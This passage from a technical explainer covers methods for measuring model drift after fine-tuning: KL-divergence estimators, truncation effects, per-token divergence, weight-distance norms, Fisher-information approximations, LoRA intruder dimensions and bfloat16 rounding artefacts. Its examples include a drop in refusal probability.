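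Off-by-one errors are easy to make in step 4. A model's scores at each token are for the next token, so the prediction for the first response token is at the last prompt token. A program that masks every prompt position will discard that prediction, which in the example above is the choice between "Sure" and "Sorry". Comparing the starting checkpoint with itself won't reveal the mistake, because the KL is zero at every position.

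Both models must use the same vocabulary. Fine-tuning code sometimes adds new tokens, such as extra chat markers, to which the starting checkpoint can give no probability. If the fine-tuned model gives them any, the reverse KL is infinite. It is better to decide how to handle such tokens before measuring. One option is to leave them out of the comparison texts and renormalise both distributions over the shared vocabulary. Any unexpectedly large KL is suspect, and Lambert notes that practitioners in reinforcement learning usually take one as a sign of a bug or a broken model.

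Besides running the models, the main requirement is memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 500-token response has 75 million log-probabilities per model, about 300 megabytes at 32-bit precision. A program can avoid saving them all by processing a few dozen positions at a time and keeping only the resulting KLs.

### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

Sometimes the full distributions are not available. Serving software often returns only the log-probability of each token it generates, and training logs usually record nothing more. We can still estimate the KL from these log-probabilities, because the tokens are samples from one of the two distributions.

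Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out the estimators that most people now use, under the names $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$. Let the token come from a distribution $p$, let $q$ be the other model's distribution, and let $r = q(v)/p(v)$ for the sampled token $v$. The estimates of $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ are then

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = (r - 1) - \log r$$

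For the forward KL, $p$ is the starting checkpoint and $q$ the fine-tuned model. With model A, each possible token gives the following values.

| Token, and how often the starting checkpoint samples it | $r$ | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure", 70% | 0.571 | 0.560 | 0.157 | 0.131 |
| "Well", 20% | 2.5 | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| "Sorry", 10% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean (the true KL is 0.208) | | 0.208 | 0.194 | 0.208 |
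| Standard deviation | | 0.586 | 0.122 | 0.192 |

$k_1$ is the most direct estimate. It is unbiased, so its expected value is the true KL, but individual values vary widely and are often negative. This noise grows relative to the KL as the drift gets smaller. When two distributions are close, the variance of $k_1$ is about twice the KL, so at a true value of 0.01 nats its standard deviation is about 0.14, fourteen times the KL. Averaging over 500 such tokens leaves an error of about 0.006, so negative averages will not be rare, even though the true KL cannot be negative.

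$k_2$ is never negative and has the smallest spread in the table, but it is biased. The bias is only 7% for model A. For model B, the mean of $k_2$ is 1.130, more than two and a half times the true forward KL of 0.424, because squaring the logarithm inflates the contribution of "Sorry". $k_2$ is a reasonable estimator when changes are small and even, but it is poor at detecting a large change in a rare token.

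$k_3$ adds $r - 1$ to $k_1$. The average of $r$ over samples from $p$ is $\sum_v p(v)\,\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} = 1$, so the added term averages to zero and $k_3$ remains unbiased. The added term cancels much of the noise in $k_1$ because $r - 1$ is high where $-\log r$ is low. $k_3$ is also never negative, since $\log r$ is never more than $r - 1$.

Sources differ on how much $k_3$ helps. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, say that people often prefer it because it has lower variance than $k_1$. Amini and colleagues say that lower variance is not guaranteed, and that in their experiments the variance of $k_3$ could be unbounded. The three-token example shows that $k_3$ can have higher variance. When we estimate the reverse KL of model B from its own samples, the standard deviation is 2.98 for $k_3$ and 0.32 for $k_1$. The token "Sorry" appears about once in a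 thousand samples, and when it does, $r = 0.1/0.001 = 100$ and $k_3$ is 94.4. A batch of 100 sampled tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no "Sorry", and the average of $k_3$ is then about 0.057, little more than a third of the true 0.151. The estimator is still unbiased because the few batches that do contain "Sorry" give estimates that are far too high.

Amini and colleagues' variance formulas imply that $k_3$ is less noisy than $k_1$ only if the variance of $r$ is less than twice the sum of the forward and reverse KLs. For the forward KL of model A, the variance is 0.58 and twice the sum is 0.89, so $k_3$ is less noisy. For the reverse KL of model B, the values are 9.9 and 1.15, so $k_1$ is less noisy. In general, $k_3$ is risky where the sampling model gives almost no probability to a token to which the other model still gives substantial probability, and SFT can produce such tokens.

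The sampled-token formulas assume that the tokens come from $p$. PyTorch's developers warn in the documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* that on tokens from any other source, the result is still a nonnegative measure of difference but no longer estimates either KL. For example, applying the forward version of $k_3$ to tokens sampled from model A gives an average of 0.344, when the forward KL is 0.208 and the reverse KL is 0.234. The same mistake with $k_1$ gives −0.234, the reverse KL with its sign changed. This matters for SFT because the most convenient tokens are those of the training responses, which neither model wrote. The full-vocabulary calculation still gives a valid KL at each position of those responses.

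### Averaging over the vocabulary instead

The estimator that Amini and colleagues propose removes one of the two sources of noise. It still requires sampled responses, because averaging over all possible responses is infeasible, but at each position it replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact average of the log-ratio over the vocabulary. Statisticians call this step Rao–Blackwellization. When the responses are sampled from the right model, the estimator is the same as the five-step procedure above, so a team that runs the full calculation is already using it.

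Amini and colleagues' estimator is unbiased. They argue that it needs no extra computation, which is nearly true because a model calculates scores for the whole vocabulary anyway, though the program has to hold them in memory. They tested it by comparing GPT-2, a small model from 2019, before and after training it to write positive film reviews. Their estimator was the most stable of those they tried, and the alternatives did not meaningfully reduce the variance.

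They also offer a proof that its variance is never higher than that of $k_1$. This is correct at any single position, but there are counterexamples for the sum over a response. Suppose the starting checkpoint writes "a c" or "b c", with probability 0.5 each. The fine-tuned model starts with "a" a quarter of the time and always follows it with "c". It starts with "b" three quarters of the time and follows it with "c" only a third of the time. Both responses then have probability 0.25 under the fine-tuned model, so $k_1$ gives exactly $\ln 2 = 0.693$ for each and has no variance. The exact per-position calculation gives 0.144 for "a c" and 1.242 for "b c", which have the correct average but differ from each other. Such exact cancellation between positions is probably rare in real text, and the per-position calculation remains the best default.

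When only sampled log-probabilities are available, it is sensible to compute both $k_1$ and $k_3$ for each token. If they differ greatly, the sample is too small or a few extreme ratios dominate it. Shah and colleagues show that an unbiased estimate of the KL can still give a biased gradient, depending on where it appears in the training objective. This affects estimators used as a training penalty, but not those used only for measurement.

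### The error from keeping only the top tokens

Commercial APIs often return log-probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, and some teams store only those to save space. Each discarded token has a tiny probability, but together they can account for much of the KL divergence.

Suppose we keep only the starting checkpoint's top two tokens in the example and ignore "Sorry". This doesn't change the result for model A, because the probability of "Sorry" hasn't changed. For model B, the remaining terms add up to −0.037 instead of 0.424. Rescaling the two kept probabilities in each model to add up to 1 avoids negative results, but it gives 0.064 for model B, which is still too low by a factor of more than six.

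A better method is to treat all tokens outside the kept set as a single extra token with the leftover probability. In the example, this gives the exact answer because only one token is missing. With a real vocabulary, it gives a lower bound, because merging tokens can hide differences between the models but not create them. The kept set has to be the same for both models and should include the top tokens of each. Otherwise, a token that has become likely in only one model may be merged into the remainder.

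Sampling settings can truncate the distributions too. Under top-$p$ sampling, a program keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$, discards the rest and rescales. At $p = 0.7$, the starting checkpoint in the example can only produce "Sure", while model A can produce "Sure" or "Well". The reverse KL between these truncated distributions is infinite. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, give this as one reason for using the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which averages the KL from each model to the midpoint of the two distributions. It is the same in both directions and can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.693.

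The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite after truncation, but truncation still distorts it. For model A it is 0.054 on the full distributions and 0.247 on the truncated ones. For model B it is 0.047 on the full distributions and exactly zero on the truncated ones, because truncation leaves "Sure" as the only possible output for both models. Truncated distributions describe fairly well what users will see at those sampling settings, but they are a poor basis for measuring how far the model itself has changed, particularly where it was already confident.

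### Cross-entropy to the starting checkpoint's predictions

Kalajdzievski's measure of forgetting, mentioned earlier as a relative of the KL divergence, is the cross-entropy between the starting checkpoint's predictions and the fine-tuned model. Kalajdzievski computed it on the test portion of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. If the "predictions" are full distributions, the relation to KL is exact:

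$$-\sum_v \pi_0(v)\log \pi(v) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) + H(\pi_0), \qquad H(\pi_0) = -\sum_v \pi_0(v)\log\pi_0(v)$$

The last term is the entropy of the starting checkpoint, which measures how uncertain its predictions are. For model A, the cross-entropy of 1.010 is the sum of 0.208 of KL and 0.802 of entropy. On a fixed set of texts, the entropy doesn't change during fine-tuning, so any rise in the cross-entropy is a rise in forward KL. But the cross-entropy starts at 0.802 rather than zero, so it measures drift only after that starting value is subtracted.

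However, Kalajdzievski seems to have used single tokens as targets. The paper describes the metric as the usual next-token loss with the starting model's predicted token as the target. It also calls the metric a continuous surrogate for accuracy against that model's predictions, which suggests one predicted token per position. The paper gives no formula and doesn't state whether the token is the most probable one or a random sample.

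With a sampled token, the loss still averages to KL plus entropy, with some added noise. This no longer holds with the most probable token, and the measure in the example would be just the negative log-probability of "Sure", which is 0.357 for the starting checkpoint, 0.916 for model A and 0.106 for model B. Model B has almost lost the ability to refuse, yet its score would be lower than before training, which would imply a negative amount of forgetting.

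Kalajdzievski notes that the metric is above zero even before training because the starting model doesn't give probability 1 to its own predictions. This is true of all three versions of the metric, so it doesn't show which one the experiments used. The claim that the metric is "very similar" to KL divergence is safe if it uses full distributions or sampled tokens, but doubtful if it uses top tokens. Since the version is unknown, subtracting an entropy from Kalajdzievski's published numbers may not give a KL divergence. Anyone adopting the method today can avoid this problem by computing the KL divergence directly from the same two model runs.

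### Where in the response the change occurs

An average of 0.02 nats per token can come from a change of 0.02 at every position, or from a change of 1 nat at one position in fifty. The first might be a slight shift in style throughout, and the second a different decision at a few important points with everything else intact. The KL at each position distinguishes the two cases. The full calculation already produces these values, and storing them takes very little space.

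Meng and colleagues studied how divergence varies across a response, though for reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained on problems with checkable answers: DAPO, trained without a KL penalty, and SimpleRL, trained under tighter constraints. The trained models wrote 32 responses to each problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the researchers computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original model at each token. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little towards the end. They connect the early peak with choosing an approach to the problem, and the late rise with formatting the answer and stopping.

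To test whether the few changed positions mattered, they generated responses with one model and took tokens from the other only where the two diverged strongly. When the original model wrote the response and an average of 38 tokens, less than 4% of the total, came from SimpleRL, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 8% to over 25%, roughly SimpleRL's level. When SimpleRL wrote the response and 29 tokens came from the original model, accuracy fell back to about 8%. DAPO had improved more and needed more substitutions, 280 tokens or 7.8%, to pass 44%. Many of the original model's tokens looked sensible in context. Each substitution changes the text that both models continue from, which presumably explains why so few substitutions affect accuracy so much.

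These percentages depend on the truncation and the threshold used. The main analysis truncated the distributions at top-$p$ 0.7, which gives a divergence of exactly zero at many positions where both models are confident, as happened with model B. Meng and colleagues also estimated the divergence on the full distributions and again found that most positions had barely changed, so truncation doesn't explain the result. But in much of the analysis they use a threshold of 0.1 for a strongly divergent position, and models A and B both fall below that on their full distributions. A position where refusals have dropped from 10% to 0.1% would count as nearly unchanged. That is acceptable for studying how a model solves mathematics problems, but for safety prompts one would want a lower threshold or the forward KL.

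Meng and colleagues found a different pattern for SFT when they fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 42,000 reasoning examples for five epochs and compared it with DAPO. The SFT model had many more strongly changed positions, and its divergence was again highest near the start but stayed elevated throughout the response. Where the fine-tuned models diverged from the original, over 80% of DAPO's new first-choice tokens were already among the original model's top three, while SFT more often promoted tokens from well outside the top three. This was one fairly heavy SFT run on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, so learning another model's way of writing may explain much of how widespread the changes were. A short run on responses close to the model's own style could well look different.

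For an SFT run, the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles of the per-position KL are worth reporting alongside the mean, as is the average over the first few tokens of the response. In intermediate checkpoints of a smaller DAPO run, Meng and colleagues found that the highest percentiles grew faster than the rest as training went on, and the median would have shown almost none of this change. It also helps to read the twenty or so passages with the highest KL, because a list of tokens without their context reveals very little. In Meng and colleagues' data, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at strongly changed positions, although the models hardly differed at most of its occurrences.

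## Measuring how far the weights have moved

A weight distance is the size of the difference between the fine-tuned model's parameters and the starting checkpoint's. Unlike a KL divergence, it can be computed without any texts, and the result is exact and repeatable. But it is hard to interpret, because two updates of the same size can have very different effects on the text a model generates.

### Norms of the difference

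Let $W_0$ be a weight matrix in the starting checkpoint, $W$ the same matrix after fine-tuning, and $\Delta W = W - W_0$. Three norms are in common use:

$$\|\Delta W\|_1 = \sum_{i,j} |\Delta W_{ij}|, \qquad \|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij}^2}, \qquad \|\Delta W\|_2 = \max_{\|x\| = 1} \|\Delta W x\|$$

The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The Frobenius norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, or the L2 norm if one writes the entries out as a list. The spectral norm is the largest effect that the change can have on the matrix's output, given an input vector of length 1. (The notation is confusing, because $\|\cdot\|_2$ means the L2 norm for a vector and the spectral norm for a matrix.)

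Changing one weight by 1 and changing 10,000 weights by 0.01 each both give an L2 distance of 1, but the L1 distances are 1 and 100. L1 is therefore more sensitive to small changes spread over many weights. The spectral norm depends on how the changes line up, as two small updates show:

$$\Delta W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

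$\Delta W_A$ and $\Delta W_B$ both have an L1 norm of 0.6 and a Frobenius norm of 0.424, but their spectral norms differ. $\Delta W_A$ has a spectral norm of 0.3 and changes the output by the same amount for inputs of the same length, regardless of direction. $\Delta W_B$ has a spectral norm of 0.424. It has its full effect when the two input values are equal and no effect when they are equal in size but opposite in sign.

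The stable rank of an update is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm, and it roughly counts the directions over which the update spreads. It is 2 for $\Delta W_A$ and 1 for $\Delta W_B$. Exact rank is less useful because a little numerical noise in every entry is enough to give a matrix full rank.

For a whole model, the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the changes in each matrix. Large matrices dominate this total, so it also helps to divide each matrix's distance by its original norm. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose weights have a typical size of 0.02 has a Frobenius norm of about 82, so a distance of 0.82 is a relative change of 1%. The same distance could be a drastic change for a short vector of normalisation weights.

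### What these measures cost and where they help

Weight distances take little compute. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, but a program can load one matrix at a time from each checkpoint and needs no graphics processor. The program should convert both matrices to 32-bit numbers before subtracting. The spectral norm takes a little more compute and is usually found by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $\Delta W$ and its transpose until the vector's direction settles.

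The simplest use of weight distance is to check that a run did what its configuration specified. Frozen layers should have a distance of exactly zero. If every matrix has changed by a large fraction of its norm after a short run, the most likely explanation is that someone loaded the wrong starting checkpoint.

Weight distances also show which parts of the model changed. A plot of relative distance by layer, with separate lines for the attention and feed-forward matrices, can reveal that most of the movement is in a few late layers. No output measure would show this directly. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, list weight displacement among the diagnostics for choosing which layers and modules to train with LoRA. They changed their reward design as well as their LoRA settings, so the improvements they report cannot be credited to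 the diagnostic alone.

The layer that moved most may not be the one that changed the model's behaviour. A direct test is to restore that layer's original weights, leave the rest of the fine-tuned model unchanged, and recompute the KL on the comparison texts.

### Measuring a LoRA update

For LoRA, drift should be measured on the merged update, $\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, because the separate norms of $A$ and $B$ are misleading. $A$ starts with random values, so its norm is well above zero at step 0, when the drift is exactly zero. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ would also change both norms without changing the model.

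A program can compute the merged norm without building the full matrix:

$$\left\|\tfrac{\alpha}{r}BA\right\|_F^2 = \left(\tfrac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 \mathrm{tr}\left[(B^\top B)(AA^\top)\right]$$

Both matrices in the trace are only $r \times r$. The factor $\alpha/r$ is easy to forget but can matter a great deal. At rank 256, it is 0.031 if $\alpha = 8$ and 2 if $\alpha = 2r$. Both settings are common, and the factor differs 64-fold between them. Some software uses $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ instead.

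The rank setting is only an upper limit on how many directions the update uses. The effective rank estimates how many it uses in practice. With singular values $\sigma_i$ (the amounts by which the matrix stretches its separate input directions), it is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

A rank-4 update with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4. An update with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 2.2 but a stable rank of 1.03, because stable rank squares the singular values, which gives the largest one more weight. Anyone reporting an "effective dimension" should therefore give the formula.

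In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found that LoRA updates had a much smaller effective rank with $\alpha = 8$ than with $\alpha = 2r$. The models with $\alpha = 8$ also forgot more, although both settings did equally well on the target task. But effective rank was not enough to explain the behavioural differences they saw between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

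### Why equal distances can mean unequal change

Some changes to the weights have no effect on a model's outputs, while others of the same size could ruin the model. In most current language models, a layer normalises its activations, multiplies them by learned gains and passes them to several weight matrices. Doubling the gains and halving those matrices would leave every output the same but move each matrix by half its norm.

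For small changes, a standard calculation gives the relation between a weight update and the KL it causes. Write $\theta_0$ for all the starting weights, $\Delta\theta$ for the update, and $g_v$ for the gradient of $\log \pi_0(v)$, the starting checkpoint's log-probability of token $v$. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\log \pi_{\theta_0 + \Delta\theta}(v) \approx \log \pi_0(v) + g_v^\top \Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top H_v \Delta\theta$$

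where $H_v$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The forward KL is the average over $\pi_0$ of the old log-probability minus the new one, so

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx -\mathbb{E}[g_v]^\top \Delta\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top\, \mathbb{E}[H_v]\, \Delta\theta$$

The average gradient is zero. Since $g_v = \nabla\pi_0(v)/\pi_0(v)$, weighting it by $\pi_0(v)$ and summing gives the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. Differentiating once more gives $H_v = \nabla^2\pi_0(v)/\pi_0(v) - g_v g_v^\top$, and the first part averages to zero for the same reason. What remains is

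$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\left[g_v g_v^\top\right]$$

$F$ is the Fisher information, averaged over the positions in a set of comparison texts and over the tokens that the starting checkpoint might produce at each position. The reverse KL has the same second-order approximation, so the order of the two models hardly matters for very small updates.

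Suppose an update has length 0.05 and points along a direction in which $F$ has curvature 100. The KL is about $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.05^2 \times 100 = 0.125$ nats. Along a direction of curvature 0.01, an update of the same length gives a KL of about 0.0000125 nats, ten thousand times less. The weights would have to move 5 units in that direction, a hundred times further, to reach the same KL as the first update.

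The Fisher matrix for an 8-billion-parameter model would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so nobody can store it. For one particular update there is no need to, because

$$\Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[(g_v^\top \Delta\theta)^2\right]$$

This is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of a sampled token changes as the weights move along the update. One can estimate it by sampling from the starting checkpoint, computing gradients and taking their inner products with $\Delta\theta$. The tokens must come from the model's own distribution, because taking them from the dataset gives a different matrix, for which the derivation doesn't hold.

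The Fisher form needs texts and gradients, so it loses the main convenience of weight distance. If both models and the texts are available, measuring the KL directly is more accurate and takes less compute. The Fisher form is more useful for predicting the effect of an update before making it, as Jung and colleagues do when choosing training data.

### The diagonal approximation in elastic weight consolidation

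Elastic weight consolidation, the method Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, uses a version of this quadratic form as its penalty. It keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, with one number $F_i$ for each weight, so the stored diagonal is the same size as the model. Each weight contributes the term mentioned earlier, $\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$, and the sum over all the weights is $\lambda$ times the diagonal approximation to the KL on the old task.

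Kirkpatrick and colleagues reached it differently, through Bayes' rule. Training on the old task gives a probability distribution over weights that would fit that task. They approximated this distribution as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with the Fisher diagonal as the precision (the inverse of the variance). A high precision means that the old task determines the weight tightly.

The diagonal treats each weight as if it acted alone. Suppose two weights have the Fisher matrix

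$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 99 \\ 99 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

If both weights increase by 0.05, the full quadratic form gives 0.4975 nats. If one increases by 0.05 and the other decreases by 0.05, their effects almost cancel and the full form gives 0.0025 nats. The diagonal approximation gives 0.25 nats in both cases, which is about half the full value for the first update and a hundred times the full value for the second. When more than two weights act together, the diagonal approximation can understate the KL by a larger factor.

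Using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix may be tolerable for a training penalty, which only has to discourage the worst changes, but it is much less satisfactory for measurement. Networks contain many groups of weights that can compensate for one another, such as the gains and matrices described above, so a diagonal Fisher-weighted distance should not be reported as a KL in nats.

### Where the quadratic form fails

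Even the full Fisher matrix describes the curvature only near the starting checkpoint. For an update of length at most $\epsilon$, Jung and colleagues bound the error of the quadratic approximation by $M\epsilon^3/6$, where $M$ limits how fast the curvature changes. Doubling the length multiplies the quadratic term by four and the error bound by eight. The approximation is therefore sound for small enough updates, but $M$ is hard to know for a large model, so the bound doesn't show whether the update from a given SFT run is small enough.

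The approximation is particularly poor where the starting checkpoint is confident. Suppose the checkpoint has only two possible replies, a refusal and an answer, and a single weight $z$ sets the probability of refusing to $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The Fisher information for $z$ is the product of the two probabilities, so at $z = 5$, where the model refuses 99.3% of the time, it is only 0.0066. If fine-tuning moves $z$ to 0, the model refuses half the time. The quadratic form gives $\frac{1}{2} \times 25 \times 0.0066 = 0.083$ nats, but the true forward KL is 0.653 nats, almost eight times as much.

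For a move from $z = 0$ to $z = 1$, the approximation gives 0.125 nats and the true value is 0.120. The approximation's accuracy here depends less on the length of the update than on how much the curvature changes along the way. For a firmly trained refusal, the Fisher information can be near zero at the start and much larger a short distance away.

As Jung and colleagues note, the estimated Fisher matrix is also rank-deficient whenever there are fewer reference samples than trainable parameters, which is always the case for a large model. With 1,000 samples, the estimated effect of moving the weights is zero in all but at most 1,000 directions, including many that would change the outputs on other texts. Jung and colleagues reduce the problem by working in a small subspace built from the leading directions.

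For LoRA, it is better to evaluate the quadratic form on the merged update than to treat $A$ and $B$ as the weights. At step 0, $B$ is zero, so changing $A$ has no effect on the output and the Fisher information for $A$ is exactly zero. Once $B$ has moved, changes in $A$ do affect the output.

### A hundredfold difference in distance at similar accuracy

A comparison of two training methods other than SFT shows most clearly how weakly weight distance and output change can be related in a real model. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on four tasks, one after another. They used GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method mentioned earlier, and evolution strategies, which need no gradients. At each step, an evolution strategy adds random noise to copies of the model's weights, scores each copy on the task, and moves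 the original weights towards the noise that scored well.

The two methods trained the model on one task at a time. When the evolution strategy ran for 100 steps, their final accuracies were within seven percentage points of each other on every task, but they had moved the weights very different distances. The table gives results after Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle and the first task in the sequence. Accuracy and KL are averages of three runs, and the KL is the reverse KL from the starting checkpoint, in nats.

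| After training on Countdown | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Countdown | 74.5% | 69.2% |
| L2 weight distance | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Stable rank of the update | 1,100 | 60 |
| KL on Countdown | 0.206 | 0.376 |
| KL on mathematics | 0.062 | 0.052 |
| KL on chemistry | 0.132 | 0.040 |
| KL on reading comprehension | 0.133 | 0.049 |

On Countdown, the evolution-strategy model had moved 87 times further in weights than the GRPO model but had the smaller KL. Putting these figures into the quadratic form gives a curvature of about 0.75 along the GRPO update and about 0.00005 along the evolution-strategy update, some 14,000 times lower. The KLs are too large for the approximation to be precise, but its error could not plausibly explain a difference of that size.

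Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. Most directions in weight space barely affect the reward, so the selected noise in those directions is just noise, and it accumulates. With step size $\alpha$, $T$ steps, $d$ weights and $N$ noisy copies per step, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\Delta\theta\|^2 = \frac{\alpha^2 T d}{N}$$

Their settings were $\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$ and 100 steps per task, with about 4 billion weights. The formula gives a distance of 86.6 after the first task and 173.2 after the fourth, close to the measured 87.28 and 173.00. It therefore predicts almost the entire distance without any information about what the model was trained to do.

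The random movement may have done some harm. The evolution strategy's KL on the three other tasks was about 1.2 to 3.3 times GRPO's, though not 87 times. By the end of the sequence, its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had fallen by 3.7 points, while GRPO's had risen by 0.8. But on IFEval, an instruction-following test, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Hoy and colleagues suggest that a model can drift some distance across a plateau before its general abilities begin to decline.

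SFT uses gradients and adds no deliberate noise to the weights, so two SFT runs with similar results are unlikely to differ this much. The comparison still shows that you can't tell how much a model's outputs changed from a weight distance without knowing how the training method produced that distance. Shenfeld and colleagues also found only weak correlations between weight distance and forgetting across more similar methods.

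### Some starting checkpoints are easier to disturb

The curvature depends on the starting checkpoint, so the same weight distance can do more damage to one model than to another. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied this in SFT to explain earlier findings that longer pretraining can improve a model but leave it worse after fine-tuning.

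Sharpness here means the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. With simple gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, training becomes unstable in directions whose curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, which keeps sharpness near that level. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which raises the threshold, so the model can settle in a sharper region. Language models are trained with more complicated optimisers, so it isn't certain that this theory applies to them.

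Measuring the largest curvature directly takes too much compute for a large model, so Rofin and colleagues add Gaussian noise to all the weights and measure the KL between the noisy model and the original on pretraining text. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ per weight, the quadratic form gives an expected KL of about $\frac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the sum of the Fisher curvatures in all directions. The proxy therefore measures total curvature rather than the maximum, although they checked that it reflected true sharpness in a 14-million-parameter model.

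Rofin and colleagues found that the sharpness proxy rose during pretraining in all five model families they examined. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it, the proxy stayed flat until the learning rate fell and then rose steeply. When the researchers fine-tuned successive SmolLM3 checkpoints for the same number of steps, forgetting increased suddenly at the same point in pretraining.

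The timing makes the learning-rate explanation convincing but does not prove it. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that establishing causation would require repeating part of pretraining with a different learning-rate schedule. Most of their models also had only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

They also found that, at the same SFT training loss, a higher fine-tuning learning rate led to more forgetting. They argue that the size of the weight update doesn't trivially explain this, because all the runs had made equal progress on the SFT objective. But runs with the same training loss can differ in how far their weights have moved, so the runs with higher learning rates may still have moved further.

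Weight distances are much safer to compare between runs from one starting checkpoint than between different models. Random noise can help show how much a given distance affects the outputs. One can add noise to each matrix of the starting checkpoint, with the same Frobenius norm as that matrix's update, and measure the KL from the starting checkpoint for the noisy and fine-tuned models on the same texts. If the fine-tuned model has 50 times the KL of the noisy model, the outputs are far more sensitive to the update than to random changes of the same size. If the two KLs are similar, most of the distance may be in directions that hardly affect the outputs.

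### New directions in LoRA-tuned weights

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked at the directions an update introduces as well as its size. Any weight matrix can be split into components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a singular value that sets its strength. After full fine-tuning, the strongest components of a matrix usually still closely matched components from the starting checkpoint, but after LoRA, some of the strongest had no close match. Shuttleworth and colleagues named these "intruder dimensions".

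To count intruder dimensions, a program takes the singular vectors with the ten largest singular values in each fine-tuned matrix and computes the cosine similarity of each to every singular vector of the original matrix. A vector counts as an intruder if its highest similarity is below a chosen threshold. This can happen even though the original vectors form a complete set of directions, because in 4,096 dimensions a vector spread evenly over the set has a cosine similarity of only 0.016 to each.

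Llama 2 7B models fine-tuned with LoRA had intruders at ranks up to at least 256. A rank-2,048 version trained on mathematics had none with the usual setting of $\alpha = 2r$, and full fine-tuning almost never produced them. In RoBERTa, a small 2019 model that fills in missing words, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.971 with forgetting across learning rates and stages of training, compared with 0.59 in Llama 2 7B. The number of intruders had no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task in either model.

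They then tested whether the intruders caused the forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing these components to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. When they instead weakened original components of similar strength, forgetting increased.

The experiment is good evidence that this part of the update caused forgetting and contributed little to the new task. It is weaker evidence that intruders do more harm than other changes of the same size. Weakening an intruder probably moves the matrix back towards its starting values, while weakening an original component moves it further away, so one would expect opposite results even if intruders were no more harmful than other changes. A fairer comparison would be to remove an equally large part of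 the update that contained no intruder.

LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning in these experiments, except at high learning rates, where there were many intruders. It also did worse than full fine-tuning when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. Each task added its own intruders. A team that merges updates repeatedly can count the intruders as a check. This takes little compute and needs no texts, though it does require a full singular value decomposition of every matrix.

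### Changes that disappear in rounding

The number format can also distort a weight comparison. Many training programs use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values but stores each to only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step would change a weight near 0.02 by 0.00001, the program rounds the result back to the old value. A hundred such steps in the same direction should add up to 0.001, but the weight never changes if the program rounds after every step.

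Smaller weights have finer spacing in bfloat16, so a small update can change some of them while larger ones stay fixed. The difference between the checkpoints then contains many exact zeros, which makes it look as though training adjusted only a small set of weights. Previous work had reported that reinforcement learning makes sparse updates and SFT dense ones. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, a 32-bit format with far finer spacing, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared. They concluded that reinforcement learning had been making changes too small for bfloat16 to record. Every training method they tested produced full-rank updates.

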